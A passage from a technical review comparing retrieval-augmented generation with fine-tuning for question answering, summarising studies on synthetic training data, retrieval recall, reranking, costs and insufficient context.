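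The quality of the pairs also mattered. A small model built for writing questions produced more than twelve times as many pairs as a larger general-purpose model, but the larger model's pairs gave better results. After full training on the small model's pairs, StableLM2 answered only 6% of the questions correctly when given the right summary.

Small models benefited most from combining RAG with fine-tuning. Among those with up to 3 billion parameters, QLoRA training improved RAG in 20 of 21 comparisons. Among the five larger models, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, by less than 4 points each time. Soudani and colleagues also improved RAG with less compute by repeating the most relevant retrieved sentence or document at the top of the prompt. They report that this beat every combination that involved fine-tuning.

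### Questions about the events of 2024

In January 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning clearly performed best on four-option multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. The questions required the model to combine several pieces of information.

| Model | Untrained | Continued pretraining | RAG | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
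| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The surprising results are in the last column. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same 200-token pieces of text (about 150 words each), so the two sets must often have covered the same facts. The supervised models therefore trained on many of the answers in almost the form the test required, while the model that went through continued pretraining had only the articles.

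The models also answered in different ways. The supervised ones had a classification head, an extra layer that gives each option a score, and were trained on thousands of questions in this format. For the other methods, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D as its next token. Two of the three models had no instruction tuning, which helps with such requests. With RAG, the instruction-tuned model scored 8 to 10 points higher than the other two, so trouble with the format may have lowered RAG's scores.

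Results on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions, suggest that practice with the format can greatly improve accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy on the physics questions from 35% to 81%. Much of the science was probably already in the pretraining data, and continued pretraining on 17 million science sentences raised accuracy by less than a point. Most of the 45-point gain on QASC therefore probably came from learning the task. The gain on the 2024 events was 54 points.

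Continued pretraining may also have done so little here because Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to parts of the attention layers, which could have limited how many new facts the models stored. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned almost no new facts when they trained only those layers.

Still, format alone seems unlikely to take a model to 81% on events when it had been trained on no documents about them. The model either learned facts from the training questions or picked up clues in the options. For instance, GPT-4 and DeepSeek may both have tended to make the right option more detailed. Splitting the data by event would help separate these explanations. If a model trained only on questions about January to June also scored high on July to December, that would point to clues in the options.

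This kind of overlap may suit a business with a fixed handbook and a predictable set of questions. The 81% is much weaker evidence of performance on questions that nobody thought to write in advance.

### Training on hundreds of times the source text

Ovadia and colleagues used at most ten paraphrases. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained on up to 700 million tokens of model-written text about 265 stories from QuALITY, a reading test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. The RAG system they compared against was also stronger than the earlier ones. It fetched 128 pieces of text, reranked them and kept eight.

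The researchers first tried four existing ways of enlarging the collection for Llama 3.1 8B:

- questions and answers, with a short explanation in each answer;
- simple rephrasings of the stories;
- EntiGraph documents, which describe how the people and things in a story are related (a method for small collections that also appears in the dissertation of Zitong Yang (2026), *Continually Self-Improving AI*);
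- Active Reading documents, for which a model first proposes ways to study the story and then rewrites it accordingly.

All four levelled off below RAG as the amount of text grew, with a relative gap of 4.6%. Using a 70-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one to write the text barely changed results with questions and answers, but improved results with documents by 4.5% on average. Training on answers without explanations gave poor accuracy.

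Han and colleagues suspected that the questions mainly taught the model how to recall facts, while the documents supplied the facts. To check, they mixed documents about the stories with questions about medical records. The mixture worked better than the story documents alone, although the medical questions contained nothing about the stories. Questions about the stories helped even more. Jang and colleagues similarly found that practice with unrelated facts made new facts easier to recall.

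Accuracy kept rising with an even mixture of questions and Active Reading documents, by roughly the same amount for each doubling of the text. The model matched RAG at about 350 million tokens. At 700 million tokens it reached 67.0%, which is 1.7 percentage points (2.6% in relative terms) above RAG's 65.3%. The final recipe also focused each document on a particular question, which made the documents more varied and raised accuracy to 68.2%.

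The researchers then tried this recipe on a second model and two more collections:

| Test | Model | RAG alone | Trained, no retrieval | Trained, with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories) | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY (stories) | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
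| FinanceBench (company reports) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench (company reports) | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

The trained model beat RAG in five of the six settings, and the average relative gain was again 2.6%. Some of these margins are small. On FinanceBench's 150 questions, the trained Llama model beat RAG by about seven questions and the trained Qwen model lost by about five. On LongHealth's 400 questions, the trained Llama model won by about five. The researchers also trained at two or more learning rates and reported the best result, which slightly favours the trained models.

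QuALITY is poorly suited to testing a system that reads excerpts, because a question may depend on the whole story. The stories average about 6,000 tokens and would fit in either model's prompt, so a system that found the right story and supplied all of it might do better than one that supplied eight excerpts. The RAG score that Han and colleagues describe as a ceiling applies only to the pipeline they tested.

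The firmest result, shown in the last column, is that adding RAG to the trained model beat RAG alone in all six settings, by an average of 5.9 points, or 9.1% in relative terms. Ovadia and colleagues, however, had found that training made RAG worse. Han and colleagues included worked answers with explanations in their training text and mixed in 10% ordinary web text to limit forgetting. Both choices may have helped the model keep its ability to read a passage.

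#### The price of the extra text

The 265 stories contain about 1.6 million tokens, so 700 million tokens is about 440 times the source. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter of the writer, and training on it takes six per parameter of the model being trained. With the 70-billion-parameter writer and the 8-billion-parameter model, the total is

$$(2 \times 70 \times 10^9 + 6 \times 8 \times 10^9) \times 700 \times 10^6 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20}$$

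operations, and about three quarters of that goes on writing. Han and colleagues put the time at 18.5 hours on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor. This assumes that the processor always runs at its peak speed, which it never does, and it leaves out the work of reading the source before each rewrite.

That takes little computing time for a small collection. A handbook of 50,000 tokens would need about 22 million tokens of synthetic text at the same ratio, which would take a little over half an hour at peak speed. The shop would have to test whether the ratio held for its handbook.

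Larger models seem to need less training text to match RAG. Han and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that, on QuALITY, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters would need 102 times as much text as the source, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, because these training runs stopped at 88 million tokens, about 55 times the source.

### Retrieval at different model sizes

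Han and colleagues started from models that had already been trained, while *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, from April 2026, looks at the same choice during pretraining. The researchers trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave each one a searchable index of more web text. They tested the models on nine question sets, mostly about science, general knowledge and common sense.

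An index with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain observed from retrieval, and indexes up to 20 times larger added little. This is probably because of the kind of question, since a random sample of the web will contain something useful about most school science topics. A shop would still need to index its whole handbook, because the return period for the K-40 may be on only one page.

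Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in small models with little pretraining, but it improved multiple-choice accuracy more in large models with more pretraining. A retrieved passage can make the right answer more probable without changing the model's choice if it also makes a wrong option more probable.

Retrieval helped even when the index contained only text from the model's pretraining data. For models with 728 million parameters or more, such an index gave 72% to 92% of the gain from an index of new text. Khandelwal and colleagues had found a similar benefit from storing a network's own training text. A model fine-tuned on a collection may therefore still benefit from searching it, as Han and colleagues' combined results also suggest.

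### Moving the search inside the model

In August 2026, the group behind the token-by-token theory of benefit and detriment proposed removing the search engine altogether. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, trained a model to write out a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. They built it in four steps:

1. They copied the feedforward layers of Qwen3. A small router chooses, for each token and layer, whether to use the original or the copy.
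2. They trained the copy to memorise the collection and left the original weights alone.
3. They fine-tuned the router and a part of the copy that controls recall, using examples in which the model reproduces a stored passage before it answers.
4. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for recalling the right passage and for answering correctly.

The collection contained 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, with English translations. The 10,000 test questions covered articles that the model had memorised but had seen no training questions about, so the test avoids the overlap in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The model also had to write its answers instead of choosing from options, and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each one matched the correct answer.

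| Method | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Full fine-tuning on articles and questions | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RAG, first passage only | 33.8% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| RAG, best three after reranking | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 8 to 14 points below the best RAG pipeline, whereas in Yang and colleagues' test, supervised fine-tuning had scored 13 to 16 points ahead. The two experiments differ in many ways, including collection size, but one would expect this reversal if overlapping questions had produced much of the earlier lead.

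RING did better than ordinary fine-tuning. At 8 billion parameters, it scored below the best RAG pipeline in both languages. At 14 billion, it led by 3 points in English and trailed by 2 in Chinese. Part of the English lead arises because RAG was less accurate with the larger generator than with the smaller one. This is unexpected, since both used the same retriever, and may mean that the prompt or settings suited the larger model less well. Compared with the best RAG result at either size, the larger RING model led by 1.7 points in English and trailed by 3.1 in Chinese.

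Xu and colleagues also report that RING, at 8 billion parameters, produced its first token after 0.4 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the best RAG pipeline. But RING generates a recalled passage of about 200 tokens before it answers. A RAG system can start with the answer, so the difference in how long users wait for it is smaller than these figures suggest.

Apart from the GPT models in the agricultural trial, all the models in these comparisons started with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and current leading models are far more capable. Han and colleagues' larger models needed less synthetic text to match RAG, but in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, larger models gained more accuracy from retrieval. These results don't show which of these opposing effects would be stronger in a much larger model.

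### Running costs and updates

A shop using a language model to answer customers' questions would pay for fine-tuning before the first question, and for most of RAG as questions came in. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) lists the factors that determine each cost. For RAG, they include the number and length of the passages, the price of embedding them, the price of each search and how many passages go into the prompt. For fine-tuning, they include the number of question-answer pairs and the price of training on them.

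As a rough calculation, suppose the shop trains an 8-billion-parameter model on its handbook with Han and colleagues' recipe, which takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. With RAG, the same model might read 4,000 tokens of passages for each question, which takes about $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations. Training would then use less computation overall after about 65,000 questions, if the handbook stayed the same and the trained model needed no retrieval. This estimate excludes searching, staff time and testing.

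Handbooks change, however. If the return period for the K-40 drops from 45 days to 30, a RAG system needs one page replaced in its index. A trained model needs new synthetic text, another round of training, and tests to check that it no longer gives the old figure and has not lost other facts. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) notes that pesticide registrations, local policies, pest alerts and weather-related advice can all go out of date, and that a model that relies on its weights may then give obsolete answers.

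Larger collections also need more compute. At 440 tokens of synthetic text per source token, the 342 million tokens of news in RING's test would require about 150 billion synthetic tokens. With the same generator and model as in Han and colleagues' estimate, this would take roughly 4,000 hours on an H100 at peak speed.

Repeated training can also make a model forget earlier material. Xu and colleagues added news articles in stages, from 20,000 to 100,000, and trained only on the new ones each time. The accuracy of a fully fine-tuned model fell from about 27% to 12%. RING stayed above 30%, but it still needed further training to take in new articles. Its developers recommend it for fairly stable collections. They warn that the model may distort a passage when reproducing it, which makes its output weaker evidence than a page from an index. They also warn that specific information is harder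 to remove from weights than from an index. For example, a shop asked to delete a customer's complaint could remove it from an index in seconds.

### Why the verdicts differ

The comparisons disagree partly because they differ in five design choices. In the table, the middle column lists the choices that make training look weaker relative to RAG, and the right-hand column lists those that make it look stronger.

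| What varied | Training looks weaker | Training looks stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the retriever | Soudani and colleagues' ideal retriever always returns the right summary | BM25 ranks the right summary first for 40% of PopQA questions |
| Amount of augmentation | Ovadia and colleagues use the plain text, or ten paraphrases | Han and colleagues use up to 440 times the source text |
| Test wording | Ovadia and colleagues write each question from one indexed passage, with enough detail to find it | Yang and colleagues use the multiple-choice format that the supervised model practised |
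| Overlap between training and test questions | Xu and colleagues test on articles that had no training questions | Yang and colleagues write training and test questions from the same 200 tokens |
| Cost of updates | Xu and colleagues add articles in stages and retrain each time | Han and colleagues train once on a fixed collection |

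## Experiments that vary how often the right passage is found

Comparisons on real documents test a RAG system at whatever recall its retriever reaches. Researchers can also vary the recall, or score the questions where the retriever found the evidence separately from those where it didn't. Either approach helps show how much of the accuracy depends on the retriever, and how good the retriever must be before RAG beats a model that answers without retrieval.

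### The basic calculation

Let $r$ be retrieval recall, $a$ the accuracy when the evidence is in the prompt, and $b$ the accuracy when it is missing. Weighting the two groups of questions by their size gives

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b.$$

Suppose the shop's retriever finds the right page for 80% of questions, and the model answers 90% of those correctly. For the other questions, the model has to guess or rely on its weights, and it answers 20% correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76.

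| | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Better retriever | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Better generator | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The better retriever halves the number of missing pages, and the better generator halves the errors on pages that are present. The better retriever helps more here because missing pages cause 16 of the original 24 points of error.

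The same equation gives the recall at which RAG draws level with a rival of accuracy $c$. Setting $ra + (1-r)b = c$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r^* = \frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

The shop needs a recall of 0.43 to match a closed-book model with an accuracy of 0.50, and a recall of 0.71 to match a fine-tuned model with an accuracy of 0.70. If the other model's accuracy is above $a$, even perfect recall is not enough to match it.

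For one system at one setting, the equation is true by definition. It becomes a prediction when a developer assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same as $r$ changes. Soudani and colleagues' PopQA results for Mistral fit that assumption well. If $a$ is 0.80, the accuracy with their ideal retriever, the results with BM25 and DPR both imply a $b$ of about 0.3. The fine-tuned model was barely more accurate than that, so the break-even recall was close to zero, which explains why even the weakest retriever beat fine-tuning.

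### Questions that need several passages

Answering whether the K-40 has a longer return period than the K-45 requires two pages. If the retriever finds each page 80% of the time and the misses are independent, it finds both 64% of the time. With $a$ and $b$ unchanged, accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.65, which is below the fine-tuned model's 0.70.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured this effect on 2,255 questions about news articles, each of which needed two to four facts. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. If misses were independent, the 82% figure would imply that all the facts were found for 33% of questions if each needed two facts, or 8% if each needed three. The observed 19% lies between these, so independence is a reasonable rough assumption here.

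Retrieving every fact mattered less for answer accuracy than these figures suggest. On a sample of 50 questions, the top four passages contained all the facts for 14%, yet GPT-5 answered 58% correctly. Even if it got every question in that 14% right, it also got about half of the others right. It may have answered some of those from its training and others from partial evidence.

### Measured values for eight models

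*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy when retrieval was correct and when it was incorrect. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles and used the web pages cited in those sentences as evidence. A fifth of the questions had a false premise, made by changing a detail such as a country or a date, and the right response was to reject the question. The models received the top five documents, and retrieval counted as correct only if these included every labelled document.

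| Model | Right, correct retrieval ($a$) | Right, incorrect retrieval ($b$) | Wrong, incorrect retrieval | Declined, incorrect retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 82.7% | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 79.4% | 45.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 76.2% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 38.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 74.4% | 41.3% | 25.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 38.4% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
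| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.8% | 38.4% | 35.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 70.2% | 33.3% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% | 52.0% |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better when retrieval failed. On average they answered correctly 44% of the time and incorrectly 21% of the time, compared with 35% and 30% for the other models. Llama-3.3-70B also gave few wrong answers, but only because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

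On questions without a false premise, the reasoning models outperformed the others mainly on questions they could already answer without documents. When retrieval failed on such questions, the reasoning models still answered correctly 82% to 90% of the time, compared with 68% to 78% for the others. The two groups differed much less when a model had neither the knowledge nor the labelled documents.

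Do and colleagues argue that failed retrieval lowers accuracy without making models invent more answers. This is roughly true of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Llama-3.3-70B, but GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-4-Scout gave wrong answers more often when retrieval failed, by 9 to 11 points.

They also conclude that improving the retriever is probably more cost-effective than buying a stronger generator. The benchmark's overall scores, which include the false-premise questions, imply a recall of about 0.76. If $a$ stayed the same, perfect retrieval would therefore raise GPT-5 from about 76% to 83% and GPT-4.1 mini from about 64% to 72%. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5 would add 12 points, but most of that gain comes from rejecting false premises. On ordinary questions it adds only 3 points, so the advice holds for a shop whose customers rarely ask about products that don't exist.

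### Accuracy when the evidence is missing

A model's closed-book accuracy can be higher or lower than $b$, so it isn't a reliable substitute. Do and colleagues tested models with retrieval on ordinary questions that the models had failed closed-book. When at least one labelled document was missing, the models still answered 40% to 54% of these questions correctly. The researchers suggest that other documents also contained the answer, or gave enough context to work it out. "Incorrect retrieval" therefore often means that the retriever missed a labelled page but the prompt still contained useful evidence.

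In other systems $b$ is much lower. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a generator that answered 83.7% of questions about well-known people and things correctly without passages. When the prompt contained three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it declined to answer all 147 times. Even ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy by about six points, because the generator no longer used its own knowledge when retrieval missed the right passage.

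A $b$ of zero can be acceptable, since a shop may prefer its system to decline rather than guess at a return period. The shop should then compare RAG with the alternatives on wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Reranking

A reranker can improve $r$ without adding passages to the prompt. Do and colleagues used one to reorder the results of an OpenAI embedding model and measured the change with nDCG@5, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right documents are nearer the top of the first five results. The score rose from 64.5 to 78.9 on single-step questions and from 49.9 to 68.6 on two-step ones. Answers also improved consistently.

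Reranking can't recover a document that the first search missed. When the question was in English but the evidence was in another language, BM25 scored 13.4 before reranking and 32.8 afterwards. A multilingual embedding model, BGE-M3, reached 73.1 with the same reranker.

Reranking also allows a shorter prompt. *RAGtifier* (2025) reports that fetching 80 documents and keeping the best 20 after reranking preserved 76.7% of the documents needed, while putting the top 50 in the prompt without reranking preserved 76.2%.

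### Changing recall without changing the number of passages

To test whether accuracy follows recall, researchers can replace evidence with other text. Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, took prompts that contained all the labelled documents and replaced some of these with similar documents until recall reached a chosen level. Both answers and citations got worse as recall fell. On Natural Questions, the cited documents supported Mistral's statements 75.0% of the time at full recall, 72.1% at 0.9, 66.7% at 0.7 and 60.8% at 0.5. The decline is almost exactly linear, as the equation predicts when $a$ and $b$ are constant.

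Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced retrieved passages with random ones. As the replacement rate rose from 10% to 30%, recall fell from 71% to 56%, and accuracy (the share of answers that exactly matched the reference) fell from 42% to 34%. Accuracy fell by about 5.5 points for every 10-point drop in recall, so $a-b$ in the equation is about 0.55.

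Accuracy can rise much faster with recall when a model has little chance of answering without the evidence. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave search agents, which can search repeatedly before answering, 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Replacing BM25 with a trained retriever raised the share of evidence documents that GPT-5 found from 62% to 79%, and its accuracy from 56% to 70%. That is about 8 points of accuracy for every 10 of recall, whereas GPT-5's values of $a$ and $b$ in Do and colleagues' test imply fewer than 3. Questions about a shop's return periods are probably more like those in *BrowseComp-Plus*, because a model has no way to know the answers in advance.

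Answer quality depends much less on another kind of recall, called search recall. Large systems often use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which saves time by skipping part of the index. Search recall is the share of an exact search's top results that this faster search also returns. When Leto and colleagues lowered it to 0.7, recall of the labelled documents fell by only two or three points, and answers became only slightly worse. *ANN Search* (2026) likewise finds that settings with apparently inadequate search recall can produce answers as good as those from exact search. A skipped passage is often replaced by one about as useful.

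### Adding passages

The easiest way to raise recall is to put more passages in the prompt, but this also changes $a$ and $b$. Muthyam's study shows how wrong a prediction can be if it ignores this. The system searched 20,958 paragraphs for the answers to 500 questions, and Muthyam varied the number and length of the passages. The averages below divide the errors into three stages. An answer counts as a generation failure if the right words were in the prompt but the output didn't match the reference.

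| Passages retrieved | Retrieval failure | Packing failure | Generation failure | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.4% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 2.9% | 37.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

In a packing failure, the search finds the right source paragraph but the answer does not reach the prompt. Retrieval failed far less often with five passages than with two, but generation failures rose by more than retrieval failures fell. Errors can also start before the search. When Muthyam cut the text into 80-token pieces and discarded very short ones, the collection lost the answers to 23 of the 500 questions. With 140-token pieces, it lost the answers to only three.

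The fall in accuracy probably has more to do with this system than with long prompts in general. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model, and the software cut off its input at 512 tokens. Because the question came after the passages, a long set of passages could push the question out of the input. With 120-token passages, accuracy dropped from 49.6% with three passages to 19.6% with five, which looks more like the effect of losing the question than of reading two more passages.

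Leto and colleagues found a smaller drop with Mistral. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 raised recall from 0.39 to 0.69, but the share of expected answers in the output fell from 38.7% to 32.8%. In the experiments by Do and colleagues, models given extra documents declined fewer questions, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

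Newer search agents can also gain little from longer result lists. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two agents 20 results per search instead of 5. Recall rose by 8.6 points and accuracy by an estimated 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). A wrong answer had been suggested earlier in the conversations, which may have made the evidence harder to use.

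A developer who changes the number of passages therefore has to measure $a$ and $b$ again. Both values also depend on which other passages are in the prompt, since some are more misleading than others.

### Losing the answer between search and prompt

Most systems limit how much retrieved text goes into the prompt. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, tested a limit of 160 tokens on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. Among questions for which the search had found every necessary paragraph, the system dropped the answer 27% of the time when it selected text to fit the limit. A small generator gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time when the answer was still in the prompt, and 11% of the time when it wasn't. The 27% is slightly too high, because a minority of the dropped answers were still present in different words. The limit was very tight,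 and a system with room for several full pages would drop fewer answers this way.

Answer quality correlated more strongly with whether the prompt contained the answer (0.50) than with recall (0.31). Bala also tested the link between having the answer in the prompt and answer quality by changing how the system selected text. On one dataset, including text from more of the relevant documents did not improve accuracy, because the prompt did not contain the answer any more often. On HotpotQA, a compression method that often deleted the answer made accuracy much worse.

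Rewriting retrieved text can also remove the answer. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) kept retrieval fixed and changed only the form of the documents, in 13 ways. They used 2,391 questions from Natural Questions and made sure that one of the five documents retrieved for each question contained the answer. For each form, they used a language model to measure how often the document with the answer still supported it.

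As a test, the last column below shows the equation's result for Qwen 3.5 9B, one of their four generators. Here $r$ is the share of answers kept, $b$ is the model's closed-book accuracy of 40%, and $a$ is 0.82, calculated from the original documents.

| Form of the documents | Length | Answers kept | Accuracy | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% | used to set $a$ |
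| Every paragraph reworded | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| About half the words deleted | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| Short summary written for the question | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% | 79.9% |
| Predictable text deleted | 51% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| Snippet chosen by a reranking model | 3.5% | 74.3% | 68.3% | 71.1% |
| Snippet chosen by BM25 | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% | 62.1% |

The prediction is within five points for all 13 transformed versions, including those not shown. Wording and length had little effect as long as the text still contained the answer. Deleting about half the words made the text barely readable but lowered accuracy by only about two points. The short summaries also worked well, but a 70-billion-parameter model had to read every document after each question arrived, so the system took about six times as long.

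Mistral-Nemo was an exception. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% with the original documents to 77.9% with summaries about 44% as long, although the summaries lost slightly more answers. The model seems to have performed poorly on long prompts, so the increase in $a$ from shortening the text more than offset the lost answers.

A passage can also keep the answer but lose the information that identifies its subject. "Customers have 45 days to return it" is of little use if only the page's heading named the K-40. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar problem with questions that referred to a scientific paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Adding titles, abstracts and section headings back around three retrieved paragraphs improved the scores of four out of five models and lowered the fifth's. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the change in each model's score is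 uncertain.

### Oracle-context tests

An oracle context is a prompt in which the experimenter has placed the correct evidence. Testing with oracle contexts estimates $a$ on every question, including those where the real retriever fails, and so shows how much accuracy a better retriever could add.

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of questions correctly with BM25 and 35.4% with the trained retriever. When Chen and colleagues put all the evidence documents in the prompt, the model answered 93.5% correctly. Human annotators checked the remaining errors and found that the documents contained enough information to answer the questions, so those errors came from the model's reasoning.

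Retrieval errors explain only part of the difference between 35.4% and 93.5%, because the oracle also removes the need for the model to decide what to search for. Qwen3-32B rose from 10.4% to 83.3% when it was given the evidence, but with the trained retriever it had averaged fewer than one search per question, and a better retriever could not have helped on questions where it didn't search.

*CoSearch* (2026) describes a test that keeps more of the search process in place. The agent writes its own query at each step. If any candidate documents contain the final answer, the experimenters move them to the top of the ranking. Otherwise, they leave the ranking unchanged. The agent then continues from what it has read. This test measures the benefit of better ranking, but the reordering doesn't help the agent find an intermediate fact unless a document about that fact also contains the final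 answer.

Pagadala and colleagues compared several points at which agents can fail to use evidence. When the right page was placed first in the search results, agents often did not open the decisive source. Giving them the decisive passage directly, instead of a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. Even with the passage, in 19 of 51 runs Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of attempts and returned no answer. They tested each model on only about 25 questions, chosen because it had previously answered them wrongly, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary set.

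A real system can score higher than an oracle version, which is guaranteed to receive the evidence. In one comparison in *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026), the real system scored 69.7% and the oracle 67.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The result also depends on what else is in the prompt. In Ross and colleagues' study, Qwen scored 87.6% with only the document that contained the answer and 81.3% with the usual five. Five copies of the right document gave 87.7%, so the content of the other four documents caused the drop, not the extra length. An $a$ measured with the evidence alone is therefore likely to be too high for a real prompt.

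### Scoring passages by their usefulness

Recall depends on someone having labelled the right passages, and it treats every labelled passage as equally valuable. A more direct score compares the generator's answers with and without a passage:

$$\text{usefulness of } d = \text{accuracy with } d - \text{accuracy without } d.$$

A page about the K-45 that also gives the K-40's return period would score well even if nobody had labelled it. A correct page would score zero if the model already knew the answer, and a page that led the model to a wrong answer would score below zero.

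The score depends on both the passage and the generator. Ross and colleagues cite research in which the most useful passages for one generator were consistently not the best for another, so a team that changed its model would need to score its passages again. Scoring also requires the generator to answer each question many times. Checking whether the answer is in the final prompt, as Bala did, is a substitute that takes less computation, but searching for the exact words fails when answers are long and free-form. For those answers, Bala measures how many of the expected answer's words appear close together in the prompt.

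Direct tests of usefulness matter most when a system can read beyond the passages its search returns. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), agents that could open full documents made fewer searches and found a smaller share of the labelled evidence, but gave more accurate answers. Measured by recall alone, access to full documents would have seemed to make the agents worse.

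## Experiments that put misleading text in the prompt

After a retrieval error, a model can answer wrongly because the evidence is missing, because other passages distract it from the evidence, or because it accepts a false claim when it would have answered correctly from memory. Researchers study these errors by choosing the text in the prompt themselves and comparing the answers. The main experiments, from 2024 and 2025, used models that are now old. Work from 2026 suggests that unrelated text now does little harm, but that text offering a plausible wrong answer still misleads leading models.

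### Answering without enough evidence

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether the model misused the evidence or never received it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases by calling the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

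The supported answer doesn't have to be correct, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer. By this definition, an old page about the K-40 kettle is sufficient even if the return period it gives is out of date.

Human annotators labelled 115 difficult questions and their accompanying text. The text was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Right, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text |
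|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made few mistakes when the text was sufficient, but gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time when the text was insufficient. Each question accounts for about two percentage points in the last three columns, so small differences between models mean little.

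Retrieval also made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of this is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. But Gemini had declined every question without retrieval, so all its wrong answers with retrieval were new errors. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text in the prompt may make a model more confident.

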